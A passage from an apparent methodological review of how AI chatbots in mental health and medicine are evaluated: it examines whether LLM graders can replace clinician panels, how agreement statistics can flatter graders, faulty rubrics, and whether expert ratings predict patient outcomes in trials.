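| The model writes better replies than professionals to single messages of this kind | Vignettes |
| The model gives a crisis number when someone mentions suicide | A scripted exchange |
| The model responds suitably to problems that real clients have described | A replay, up to the point where the client would have reacted |
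| The model can follow a treatment plan with clients who behave in specified ways | Simulated users |
| The model diagnoses known cases as well as physicians in typed consultations | Actors who present the same cases to both |
| Clinicians rate the model's sessions above those of human therapists | Real people whom researchers randomly assign to one or the other |
| People make better decisions when they use the model | Real users, a control group and a record of what they decide |

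The designs lower in the table don't replace those above them. A script can include a suicidal disclosure every time, while even a large trial with real patients may include none. A developer could use scripts and simulated clients to find faults cheaply, then run a trial to see whether the system still works when people are free to be vague, stubborn or bored.

Researchers could also test directly whether vignette scores predict live performance by putting the same ten or so models, and the same professionals, through both kinds of test. If the models finished in a similar order each time, vignettes would be a reasonable way to choose between them. Vignettes could support the claim that a model beats professionals in live conversation only if the gap between the models and the professionals was also similar in both tests. Bean and colleagues came closest to such a test. They tried the same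 three models with and without users, but had no doctors talk to the same participants.

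## Can an automated grader replace the panel?

Testing the same models and professionals in both vignettes and live conversation would produce more text than most panels could read. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) had three raters with psychiatric training score ten replies to each of 1,000 short messages, which took roughly 80 to 170 hours. Language models can grade far more cheaply. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) collected about 130,000 verdicts from automated graders in 24 hours for $237. At that price, a developer can test every new version of a chatbot, but the results are only useful if the grader's verdicts match those of professionals.

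### How rubric grading works

HealthBench has become a common template for automated grading in medicine. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted part of it for Japan. The method has four steps:

1. Physicians write criteria for a particular conversation, such as "tells the user to call an ambulance".
2. They give each criterion points, which are positive for good content and negative for errors or dangerous advice.
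3. A language model reads the conversation, the response and one criterion, and marks the criterion as met or not met. It repeats this for every criterion.
4. A program adds up the points for the criteria that the response met and divides the sum by the highest possible positive total.

Suppose a user reports chest pain. The rubric gives 9 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 5 for warning them not to drive and 3 for a clear explanation, and takes away 8 for suggesting that they wait until morning. A response that recommends an ambulance and clearly explains why, but adds that the user could wait until morning, scores (9 + 3 − 8) / 17, or 0.24.

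When experts set the criteria and their weights in advance, the grader only checks whether an output meets them. When a grader instead chooses between two outputs, nobody has to write criteria, but the weight given to accuracy, tone and layout depends on the model. If the model is biased toward long or familiar-sounding text, that bias can affect every verdict.

### Macro F1

Researchers often report a rubric grader's accuracy as macro F1. For the verdict "met", let *a* be the number of cases that both the grader and a physician marked as met, and *b* the number that only one of them did. Then

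F1 = 2a / (2a + b)

Macro F1 is the average of a grader's F1 scores for "met" and "not met", which gives the two labels equal weight. HealthBench physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a grader that marked everything as met would agree with them 77% of the time. But its F1 would be 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", for a macro F1 of 0.44.

OpenAI reported a macro F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1, HealthBench's own grader. Physicians also disagree with one another. In the 400 typical HealthBench cases worked through earlier, one physician's marks would have a macro F1 of about 0.68 when scored against another's (0.85 for "met" and 0.51 for "not met"). If OpenAI compared its grader with individual physicians, the grader matched a physician about as well as another physician would.

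Han and Kim's results were less encouraging. They gave a sample of HealthBench cases to five models from three companies and took the majority verdict. Macro F1 was 0.619 with OpenAI's official grading prompt and about 0.68 with a prompt that used the original criteria but didn't ask for an explanation. They left out cases on which the physicians were tied. Nearly all HealthBench cases had two physicians, so both must have agreed on most of the remaining cases, which should have been the easier ones.

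The five models ran at low reasoning settings, so they may not have performed as well as they could. But more reasoning might not have helped. When Hisada and colleagues compared graders, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both did slightly better without it.

### A safety test for suicide risk

Some of the best results for automated grading come from VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. Spring Health, a mental health company, developed the test. One language model plays the user, the chatbot being tested replies, and another model grades the conversation.

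In *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), the grader answers up to 35 narrow questions, most of them yes/no, rather than rating the conversation as a whole. One part of the rubric covers whether the chatbot asked about suicidal thoughts, and another whether it guided the user to human help. The questions in each part begin with the most serious faults. Once the grader finds a fault, it records a rating for that part and moves on. Early versions gave the grader the whole rubric at once, and nobody could tell why it had chosen a rating. Belli and colleagues report that the narrow questions increased agreement among clinicians and between clinicians and the grader.

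The company's researchers tested automated graders on 90 simulated conversations in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation on five parts of the rubric. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus was 0.81, and that of three other graders was between 0.77 and 0.82.

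These figures are high for judgements about suicide risk, on which the psychiatrists in Jafari's study disagreed a lot. But the six clinicians had trained together, received feedback during the study and worked for the company that built the test. Clinicians elsewhere might agree less with one another and with the grader.

### Why a majority flatters the grader

A consensus is easier to match than a single rater, as the ratings of language learners' speech showed, so comparing 0.81 with 0.77 does not establish that the grader is better than a clinician. A simple calculation shows how much this can matter.

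Suppose that three raters and a grader each get 80% of yes/no items right, and that their errors are independent. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The majority is right when at least two of the three raters are right:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

The grader agrees with the majority when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 ≈ 0.74

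The grader therefore seems 6 percentage points more accurate than the raters, although it is equally accurate. With nine raters, its agreement with the majority would rise to 79%. Even a grader that was right only 73% of the time would agree with the majority of three raters as often as two raters agree with each other. In practice, raters often make the same mistakes, which reduces this advantage.

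The remedy is to compare the grader with one rater at a time. In the Spring Health data, GPT-4o differed from individual clinicians in 232 of 1,350 comparisons, and the clinicians differed from one another in 229 of 1,350. Adding GPT-4o to the panel as an extra rater gave an alpha of 0.76. The grader therefore did well, agreeing with individual clinicians about as often as they agreed with one another, but no more often.

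Hisada and colleagues' comparison has a similar problem. Two physicians independently judged whether a response met each criterion, and a group that included other physicians settled their disagreements. Nine graders scored between 0.795 and 0.851 against the final verdicts, measured by F1 averaged over "met" and "not met", while the two physicians scored 0.756 against each other.

The physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6% of the items. If the group kept those verdicts, it must have sided with one physician or the other on the rest. The average physician would then have matched the final verdict on about 88% of items (75.6% plus half of 24.4%), probably more than any of the graders. This calculation favours the physicians because their own verdicts helped to set the standard, whereas the published comparison favours the graders.

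*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison, using 82,500 verdicts on answers to Chinese medical cases. Two separate groups of physicians marked the same answers, and their macro F1 against each other averaged 0.772. GPT-5.1 scored 0.779 against one group and 0.738 against the other, so it agreed with the physicians about as closely as they agreed with each other.

A much smaller model that the researchers trained on physicians' verdicts did better, at 0.844 and 0.808. They tested it on answers from 11 models whose answers it had not seen in training. But it seems to have trained on other models' answers to the same 250 cases, so it may do worse on new cases.

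*GDPval* makes a similarly fair comparison for an automated grader that chooses between two outputs. Experts and the grader each preferred the model's work (scored as 1) or the professional's (0), or called it a tie (0.5). If an expert's score is H and the grader's is A, their agreement on one verdict is 1 − |H − A|. Agreement averaged 70.8% between two experts and 65.7% between an expert and the grader.

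That 5-point gap matters more than its size suggests, because tossing a coin would give about 50% agreement. The grader beat that by about 16 points and a second expert beat it by about 21. By that measure, the grader achieved roughly three quarters of the second expert's agreement beyond chance.

| Comparison | Two people | Grader | The grader's verdicts are compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring Health, alpha | 0.77 | 0.81 | The clinicians' consensus |
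| Spring Health, alpha | 0.77 | 0.76 | Individual clinicians, with the grader as an extra rater |
| Hisada and colleagues, F1 | 0.756 | 0.795 to 0.851 | Verdicts settled by reviewers |
| Zheng and colleagues, macro F1 | 0.772 | 0.738 and 0.779 (GPT-5.1) | Each group of physicians separately |
| *GDPval*, agreement | 70.8% | 65.7% | Individual experts |

In the table, the graders have sizeable leads only when they are compared with a consensus or a settled verdict. GPT-5.1 was barely ahead when compared with one group of physicians (0.779 against 0.772) and behind when compared with the other. The small model that Zheng and colleagues trained for the purpose, which is not in the table, had a clearer lead.

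*GDPval* is also weak evidence about conversations, because the grader compared finished work such as documents, spreadsheets and slides. OpenAI left out 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't handle them reliably, for instance when grading required internet access. The grader was built on GPT-5 and agreed less with experts about work by OpenAI's stronger models, which the paper links to evidence that models often favour their own responses.

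Removing names didn't fully hide the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. A grader biased toward a familiar style could reward it without identifying the author. OpenAI doesn't consider its grader a full substitute for expert comparison, which it still recommends.

### Generous scores for counselling

Automated graders do worse when they rate the quality of counselling on a scale. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, 15 experts and four recent models scored 18 simulated counselling sessions in Japanese. Eight to ten experts read each transcript. The scales came from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps clients find their own reasons to change.

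All the counsellors were models from 2024. In six sessions GPT-4-turbo had only a minimal instruction. In the other twelve, either GPT-4-turbo or Claude 3 Opus followed a structured prompt that required two reflections on what the client had said before each question. These are the average scores for overall quality, from 1 to 5:

| Counsellor | Experts | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
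|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, minimal instruction | 2.39 | 4.61 | 4.72 | 4.03 | 4.44 |
| GPT-4-turbo, structured prompt | 3.22 | 4.14 | 4.92 | 3.97 | 3.97 |
| Claude 3 Opus, structured prompt | 3.25 | 4.69 | 5.00 | 4.36 | 4.53 |

The graders' scores were 1.2 to 1.9 points too high on average, and subtracting a fixed amount would not correct them. The experts clearly preferred GPT-4-turbo with the structured prompt over the minimal instruction, but GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 scored it about half a point higher with the minimal instruction. Claude Opus 4.8 rated the two about equally.

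The graders did better on narrower qualities. On empathy, partnership and drawing out the client's reasons to change, all four gave the lowest scores to the sessions with the minimal instruction, as the experts did. Claude Opus 4.8's average scores for the last two qualities were also within 0.1 points of the experts'. A grader that is unreliable about overall quality may therefore still be useful for scoring a specific skill.

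The graders' explanations suggest what went wrong. They often praised a respectful tone, a clear structure and quick progress towards a plan, whereas the experts were more concerned about shallow responses to emotion, premature advice and missed chances to explore what the client wanted.

The experts also disagreed with one another. The single-rater ICC was 0.20 to 0.26 on four of the five scales and 0.03 on the fifth, which measured how well the counsellor responded when clients argued against change. Averaging the panel's ratings raised the ICC on the first four scales to about 0.8, so noise in the experts' ratings can't explain the graders' inflated scores for overall quality.

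On the fifth scale, even the average was unreliable. The simulated clients rarely resisted change, so the experts had little to judge. The graders still gave average scores of at least 4, perhaps because they treated the absence of a problem as evidence of skill.

Even when a model scored consistently, its scores were not always close to the experts'. Each model scored every transcript three times, and the reliability of a single run ranged from 0.33 to 0.96, depending on the model and the scale.

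### Missed faults in written answers

*CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that model graders were similarly generous when scoring single written answers. The study used 100 questions from Counsel Chat, each with one answer from a therapist and three from models. A pool of 100 mental health professionals rated the answers, with five rating each one. Several models then scored the same answers by the same criteria.

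Most of the model graders gave higher scores than the professionals. They often gave perfect or nearly perfect marks for factual consistency to answers written by models. For toxicity, meaning harmful, dismissive or stigmatising language, they gave every source the best possible rating, even where professionals had flagged a problem.

The researchers also asked the graders to pick out the faulty sentences, and compared their choices with the sentences that at least two professionals had flagged. Most graders found none of the toxic or incorrect sentences, and they caught only some of the unauthorised medical advice. This is more worrying than a generous average, which a developer can adjust, because the developer can't adjust for unreported faults.

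Li and colleagues also conclude that the graders ranked the models differently from the professionals, with GPT-5 as an exception. Their main example is that graders placed Gemini 1.5 Pro above GPT-4 for overall quality. This is weak evidence because the professionals scored the two models almost equally, with averages of 3.26 and 3.28.

In another part of the study, GPT-4.1 checked whether answers contained particular faults, such as recommending a specific medication. Each check was a yes/no question with a clear definition and an example. One professional reviewed 96 of the verdicts and agreed with 72.9%. Narrow questions therefore don't guarantee accurate grading. However, with only one reviewer, we can't tell how many of the disagreements were the grader's mistakes.

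Badawi and colleagues' benchmark of 1,000 conversations shows which qualities automated graders judge better. Each conversation was a single message with ten replies, one from the original human source and nine from models. Three clinical raters and four automated graders scored seven qualities from 1 to 5. The researchers left out each grader's scores for its own model's replies to avoid self-preference. The table gives the range across the four graders.

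| Quality | Consistency with clinicians in ranking models (ICC) | Grader's average minus clinicians' average |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | +0.03 to +0.40 |
| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
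| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | +0.12 to +0.25 |

Automated graders ranked the models accurately on guidance and informativeness. They scored empathy much too high, and their rankings on it look good but have wide margins of error. The graders' poor results on safety may partly reflect how similar the models were, since the clinicians' average safety scores for them all fell between 4.46 and 4.96. The set also contained too few unsafe replies to show that a grader would recognise one.

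These ICCs are based on each model's average over all the conversations, so they don't show how accurately a grader scores a single reply. On informativeness, where the rankings matched best, the typical error for one reply was about 0.9 to 1.0 points on the five-point scale. Badawi and colleagues' results therefore support using graders to compare models over many replies, but not to approve or reject individual replies.

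Newer models have since replaced most of the graders in these two studies. GPT-5's better ranking in *CounselBench* suggests that graders can improve, but the 2026 models that graded the Japanese sessions still gave inflated scores.

### When the grader favours one side

A grader that scores too high biases a comparison only if it inflates one side's scores more than the other's. If it adds 0.8 points to a chatbot's replies and 0.3 to a therapist's, a tie becomes a half-point win for the chatbot. Researchers therefore have to check the grader separately on human and model text. Good agreement with the panel on chatbot replies doesn't show that the grader will score a therapist's shorter, less polished replies accurately.

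Graders can also be too strict. In Zheng and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians judging the same criteria marked 51.0% and 54.3%. This strictness affected the ranking of models less. On the full benchmark, GPT-5.1 and the physician-trained grader shared four of their top five models, but only two of their top three.

A grader's strictness matters more when models are compared with professionals. Physicians wrote their own answers to 285 cases, and other physicians found that these met 34% of the criteria. Against that figure, the models would appear to lead by about 3 percentage points using GPT-5.1's marks for them, and by 17 to 20 points using physicians' marks. The two sets of cases differ, so neither figure properly estimates the models' lead, but changing the grader for only one side could clearly change the result.

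### When the rubric is wrong

A grader can follow a rubric exactly and still mark down good advice. Hisada and colleagues found this when they translated 79 HealthBench conversations into Japanese. One rubric, for a user with chest pain, gave 9 points for telling the user to call a Brazilian emergency number. None of 54 responses earned those points, but 48 did after physicians adapted the rubric to Japan's emergency number, 119. The score of one response by Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 0.51 to 0.84 without any change to its text.

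Checking the grader against physicians would not necessarily reveal a faulty criterion in the rubric. If both apply the criterion as written, they will agree that the response failed. High agreement shows that the grader applies the rubric as physicians would, but not that the rubric describes good care.

More than a third of the problems that the team fixed during quality control were faults in the original HealthBench rubrics rather than differences between countries. One rubric deducted 8 points for correct first-aid instructions. Another gave 7 points for stopping a medication and deducted 10 for the same thing. Other faults included duplicates and unfinished sentences.

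Overall rankings can hide such errors. The translated and adapted rubrics ranked 18 models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.82. But when the grader scored identical responses under both, its verdict changed for 17.7% of the criteria whose wording the team had revised. For criteria with the same wording, the verdict changed 7.3% of the time, which roughly indicates how inconsistent the grader ordinarily is. The translated rubrics might be nearly as good for choosing between models, but they could badly mislead someone checking whether a particular response was safe.

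### Clearer wording and agreement among graders

Han and Kim tested whether rewriting unclear criteria improves a grader, using a method that requires no human scores. They split rubrics into separate clauses, found those on which five graders disagreed most, and had Claude Opus 5.5, one of the five, rewrite them. For comparison, the model also rewrote the same number of clauses chosen at random from the rest.

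The method partly worked for news summaries. The graders came to interpret the rubric more like one another, but no more like the experts. Agreement among the graders rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, and rewriting the randomly chosen clauses produced little of that gain. Their agreement with expert ratings did not improve (estimated change −0.007, confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021).

On HealthBench, the rewriting didn't make the graders agree more with one another. Their macro F1 against physicians fell by 0.023, although this could be chance after correcting for the number of tests. The evidence that rewriting increases agreement without increasing accuracy therefore comes from news summaries, not medical conversations.

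Belli and colleagues' narrow questions seem to have worked better, perhaps because clinicians helped decide what each question meant. A model can rewrite an ambiguous criterion so that it has one meaning, but it cannot determine whether clinicians would choose the same one.

Han and Kim's results are also a reason not to treat several automated graders as an independent panel. On all three of their datasets, three Claude models agreed more with one another than three small models from different companies did. The groups differed in model size as well as company, so the cause is uncertain. If graders miss the same things, adding more of them will make the result look more certain without making it more accurate.

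### What to automate and what people should still read

Automated grading is best suited to specific, visible features of a response, such as whether a chatbot gave a crisis number, asked directly about suicidal thoughts or told the user to call an ambulance. In the Spring Health data, clinicians marked the chatbot as failing to ask about suicidal thoughts or current safety in 53% of their ratings for that part of the rubric, and GPT-4o did so in 50%.

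Faults that require more interpretation are riskier to leave to an automated grader. Clinicians recorded in 10% of their ratings that the chatbot had diagnosed the user, while GPT-4o recorded this in 1%. The form recorded only the first serious fault in each part, so these rates may understate how often the clinicians and GPT-4o found this fault. But a developer who relied on GPT-4o would probably have concluded that the chatbot almost never diagnosed anyone.

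Graders are also useful for comparing many versions of a chatbot on guidance or informativeness, where small errors average out over hundreds of replies. They are a poor basis for judging overall therapeutic quality or for claiming that a chatbot beats professionals by a few points.

Human raters should score a random sample from both sides of such a comparison, without seeing the grader's verdicts. Researchers can then correct the automated average for each side:

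corrected average = grader's average for all responses + average of (human score − grader's score) in the sample

Suppose the grader gives the chatbot an average of 4.6 and the therapists 4.0. In a sample that human raters also score, they rate the chatbot 0.9 points lower than the grader did and the therapists 0.2 points lower. The corrected averages are 3.7 and 3.8, so the chatbot's lead disappears. The correction has a margin of error, which depends on the size of the sample and how much the differences between human and grader scores vary. It also needs more than two or three raters, because so few could bias it with their own preferences.

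A random sample works well for estimating averages but poorly for finding rare dangers. The four graders in the Spring Health study identified 77% to 85% of the ratings that the clinicians' consensus put in the most harmful category. GPT-4o also used that category for about 6% of the ratings that individual clinicians considered best practice or only slightly flawed.

Suppose a grader with similar error rates checks 10,000 conversations, 100 of which contain a harmful response. It would catch about 80 of these and raise nearly 600 false alarms. Reading all the flagged conversations would be far less work for clinicians than reading all 10,000. But about 20 harmful ones would remain among the roughly 9,300 that the grader passed, and a random sample of 300 from that group would include none of them about half the time.

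To find those failures, people need to read conversations where such failures are more likely. Researchers can use scripted disclosures of suicidal thoughts, for example, or select conversations that mention medication or abuse even if the grader found no fault. Clinicians should also review cases on which graders disagree, but not only those, since graders can all miss the same problem.

Researchers need to repeat these checks when the chatbot changes, as well as when they change the grader or the rubric. The GPT-4o grader's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 for those with the newer Gemini 3. Both sets of conversations were small, but *GDPval* also found higher agreement on weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. A grader that was accurate enough for one chatbot may therefore be less accurate for its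 successor, especially if the successor's replies are close in quality to the professionals'.

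## Do higher panel ratings mean better outcomes?

Panel ratings are a substitute for outcomes that take longer to measure, such as clients' recovery or pupils' learning. They are a good substitute only if the conversations that experts rate higher also help people more.

To test whether higher panel ratings mean better outcomes, researchers need expert ratings and later outcomes for the same conversations. The raters must not know how each client fared, or they may see skill wherever a client recovered. Researchers also have to account for easy clients, who can make a therapist look good and might have recovered anyway. Few studies of chatbots have both ratings and outcomes, but researchers have studied human therapists this way for decades.

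### Rated skill and recovery in human therapy

*Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome* (Webb, DeRubeis and Barber, 2010) combined the results of 36 studies. The average correlation with patients' improvement was 0.02 for adherence (how closely a therapist follows the treatment's methods) and 0.07 for competence (how skilfully the therapist applies them). Neither was reliably different from zero. At a correlation of 0.07, competence ratings account for about 0.5% of the variation in outcome.

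The results varied a lot between studies. Competence was more strongly linked to outcomes in studies of depression and in studies that did not adjust for the therapeutic alliance (the client and therapist's bond and agreement on goals). Competence ratings may therefore partly reflect a good relationship between client and therapist.

*Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) updated this work with 62 studies. It separated studies that accounted for which therapist treated each patient from those that did not. Some therapists get better results for reasons other than technical skill, such as warmth, and a study that ignores differences between therapists can wrongly attribute those results to skill.

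| Quality rated | Correlation with outcome, therapist ignored | Correlation with outcome, therapist taken into account |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence | 0.06 (−0.03 to 0.16), 37 samples | 0.04 (−0.18 to 0.25), 8 samples |
| Competence | 0.17 (0.07 to 0.26), 32 samples | 0.03 (−0.15 to 0.21), 7 samples |
| Integrity | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.23), 4 samples | 0.23 (0.01 to 0.43), 3 samples |

Integrity combines adherence, competence and how distinct the treatment is from other therapies, though studies defined it inconsistently. The fall from 0.17 to 0.03 for competence is weak evidence of a real difference, because the 0.03 estimate comes from only 517 patients and its interval includes 0.17.

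The relation may be stronger in CBT, the treatment the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale covers. Power and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of seven CBT studies in which competence correlated at 0.24 with outcomes in general and at 0.38 with outcomes for depression.

These correlations give a rough idea of what a high panel score might be worth. On the most likely reading of Limbic's figures, its AI sessions scored about 1.9 standard deviations above the human ones. If the correlation reflected cause and effect and also held for chatbots, the expected benefit to patients would be 1.9 times the correlation:

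| Correlation used | Expected benefit, in standard deviations of outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.03 (therapist taken into account) | 0.06 |
| 0.07 (Webb and colleagues) | 0.13 |
| 0.17 (therapist ignored) | 0.32 |
| 0.38 (CBT for depression) | 0.72 |

The same panel result could therefore mean almost no benefit or a large one. Even the highest figure is well below 1.9, so a wide lead in ratings is not a reason to expect an equally wide lead in recovery.

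The relation between competence and outcomes may not be linear either. According to *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation*, a study by Branson and colleagues found no steady rise in outcomes with competence, but the most competent tenth of therapists had the best outcomes and the least competent tenth had the worst. If that pattern is real, a panel could be useful for identifying very poor work even if its rankings of ordinary work predicted outcomes poorly.

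### Why a real relation can look weak

Skill can matter and still show little correlation with outcomes if all the therapists in a study are about equally skilled. Clinical trials often produce this situation, because researchers train and supervise the therapists to keep treatment consistent. If r is the correlation among therapists in general, and u is the spread of skill in the study divided by the spread in general, the study will find a correlation of about

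r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose that r is 0.30 and that the trial's therapists vary half as much as therapists in general. The correlation falls to 0.16.

Unreliable ratings weaken the correlation further. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the ratings' reliability. With a reliability of 0.5, the 0.16 becomes 0.11, and errors in measuring the outcome would reduce it again. A moderate relation could therefore produce a result close to Webb's 0.07. Power and colleagues suspect that such problems made their correlations too small.

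Other problems can make the correlation too large. A patient who is already getting better may do the homework and talk openly, which makes the therapist's job easier. When a study had rated therapists at several points, Power and colleagues used the ratings closest to the end of treatment, when many patients would already have improved. Some of the 0.17 correlation may therefore exist because patients' recovery raised the ratings. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* notes that patients can influence how therapists behave, so raters need several sessions to judge a therapist reliably.

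Small studies are also likely to miss correlations of this size. A study needs about 270 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.17, and about 1,600 for one of 0.07. The average sample in Power's review had 90 patients.

### AI feedback for social anxiety

Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, measured whether patients improved. They randomly assigned 263 adults to six groups. Four groups worked through a nine-week online course and received written feedback on their exercises about once a week:

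| | Told that a human wrote it | Told that an AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 45 people | 43 people |
| AI feedback | 44 people | 44 people |

Another 44 people took the course without feedback, and 43 stayed on a waiting list. Participants agreed beforehand that the researchers might mislead them about parts of the treatment, and they could learn the truth afterwards.

Ten psychology students in their last semester of clinical training and three licensed psychologists wrote the human feedback. OpenAI models wrote the AI feedback, with GPT-5.1 used for most of the trial. A licensed psychologist reviewed every AI message before it was sent and changed none.

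The main outcome was the Social Phobia Inventory, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 68, on which higher scores mean more anxiety. People started at about 40. These are the estimated differences at the end of treatment, where a positive number means more anxiety in the group named first:

| Comparison | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| AI feedback against human feedback | 1.15 (−3.62 to 5.91) |
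| Told AI against told human | −0.73 (−5.52 to 4.06) |
| Any feedback against none | 0.96 (−4.69 to 6.60) |
| Any treatment against the waiting list | −13.64 (−17.96 to −9.31) |

The treatment clearly worked, but the trial could not establish that AI feedback was as good as human feedback. The researchers had decided to call AI feedback "non-inferior" if they could rule out a disadvantage of more than 3.32 points, but the interval extends to 5.91. They had planned for 480 participants and stopped early. Only 48 of the 88 people in each feedback group completed the final questionnaire, and among them the AI's estimated disadvantage was larger, at 3.12 points (−1.24 to 7.48). The main estimate is probably better because it also uses the weekly questionnaires of people who dropped out.

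Participants also rated their alliance with whoever wrote the feedback. These ratings rose during treatment, and neither the true source of the feedback nor the stated source had a detectable effect on them. People who reported a stronger alliance tended to have fewer symptoms in the next phase of treatment, but this result was weak (p = 0.037) and would not be statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

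The comparison between feedback and no feedback limits what the trial can show about quality. If written feedback adds little to this course, good and bad feedback would lead to similar outcomes, so AI could match humans even if its feedback were poor. Hlynsson and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Only 20 people in the group without feedback completed the final questionnaire, so feedback may have had a benefit that the trial didn't detect.

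Telling people that a human or an AI wrote a text can change how they rate it, but here it had no detectable effect on symptoms. The test was weak because many participants did not believe what they were told. They were asked afterwards who had written their feedback, on a scale from 0 (certainly AI) to 100 (certainly human). Those told it was human averaged only 46.5, and those told it was AI averaged 26.5.

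Because the psychologist reviewed the model's messages, the trial did not test unsupervised AI. Patients read exactly what the model wrote, but the psychologist could have stopped a dangerous message. Carlbring has received fees from OpenAI, and the team did not register the trial publicly until April 2026, as recruitment was ending.

No panel scored the feedback, so the trial cannot show whether better-rated messages helped patients more. In the study by Lamm and colleagues, clinicians rated a model's replies and therapists' replies in online CBT about equally for overall quality, which fits the small difference in symptoms in this trial. But both differences were small, and the studies involved different models and patients, so they provide little evidence about whether clearly higher ratings would mean clearly better outcomes.

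Hlynsson's team could test this with its existing data. Clinicians who don't know the source or the outcome could score the feedback each patient received, and the team could check whether patients with higher-scoring feedback improved more. With 96 completed final questionnaires, the team would have a good chance of detecting a correlation only if it were about 0.28 or higher, so it would probably need to pool data from several trials.

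### Recovery among Limbic's users

Limbic has published both ratings and outcomes for its system. Besides the trial in which clinicians scored transcripts, Rollwage and colleagues analysed 19,674 conversations from 8,920 users of the company's app. Limbic reports a recovery rate of 51.7% among users with the highest exposure to its added software and 32.8% among those with lower exposure.

Nobody assigned these users to high or low exposure. Their exposure depends partly on whether they choose structured therapy sessions, where the software does more than in open conversation. People who choose structured sessions may be more motivated, have more free time or have milder problems, any of which could help them recover even without the software.

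Motivation alone could produce numbers like Limbic's. Suppose that 65% of motivated people recover and 25% of everyone else, whatever the app does. If two thirds of the high-exposure group and one fifth of the low-exposure group are motivated, the recovery rates will be

(2/3 × 65%) + (1/3 × 25%) = 51.7%

(1/5 × 65%) + (4/5 × 25%) = 33.0%

The software would have no effect in this example. Some users were also NHS patients in treatment with a human therapist, so the rates could also differ if one group had more of these patients.

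Self-selection can also hide a benefit. Meyer, Betz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Usage Time* that some people may use a digital treatment heavily because they are in distress, while others stop early because they already feel better. In an analysis they cite, improvement was greater among people who used a programme a lot at first and then quickly stopped than among people who used it more overall. It is therefore unclear whether self-selection raised or lowered Limbic's figures, or by how much.

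Limbic's own randomised trial gives some reason for caution. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (2026), McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues randomly assigned 540 people with symptoms of anxiety or depression to the app or to a digital workbook with the same CBT material. Over six weeks, app users opened their material 2.4 times as often and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but their anxiety and depression did not fall any more than workbook users' did.

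Within the app group, people who chose to complete guided sessions had a larger fall in anxiety. This resembles the pattern in Limbic's user data, and it appeared only when the researchers compared people who had chosen for themselves whether to complete the sessions. The trial did not randomly assign anyone to guided sessions, so it doesn't rule out that they help. Limbic could test this by offering the sessions to a random half of new users and comparing everyone in the two halves, including those who declined.

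### Tutors' approval and pupils' later answers

Outcomes can be measured quickly in teaching, because a pupil's next answer shows whether the help worked. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) tested a Google model in maths lessons with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. Some pupils received prewritten hints when they got a question wrong, and the others chatted with a tutor. For each chat session, the platform chose at random whether a human tutor wrote the messages or the model drafted them for a human tutor to approve, edit or replace.

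The tutors approved 76.4% of 3,617 drafts with no changes or changes of only one or two characters. The researchers then measured how often pupils answered correctly:

| Question | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | Model with a tutor's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question again | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The paper describes the model's 5.5-point lead over human tutors on the next topic as a clear advantage, but the interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4, so the two may have been equally good. The test was also short-term and limited to maths, and the model received the correct explanation of each mistake.

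This study found both expert approval and good results, but pupils saw the messages only after the tutors had corrected them, so the results reflect the combined work of the model and the tutors. The tutors didn't review messages by human tutors in the same way, so there is no human approval rate to compare with the model's 76.4%.

Tutors' edits to the drafts would make a good test of expert judgement, because a tutor who changes a draft is in effect predicting that the new version will work better. About 44% of the edits adjusted the pace, often because the model kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience. Those edits may have kept pupils working, or they may have removed the questions that would have taught them most. Researchers could find out by randomly sending either the original or the edited message, when both are safe, and comparing pupils' answers on the next topic.

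### Rare harms

Even if ratings predict ordinary improvement poorly, experts may still be the best safeguard against serious harm. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000, a trial with 88 people in the AI group, like Hlynsson's, would have only about an 8% chance of including even one case. A trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to show that a chatbot harms two users in 1,000 when therapists harm one in 1,000.

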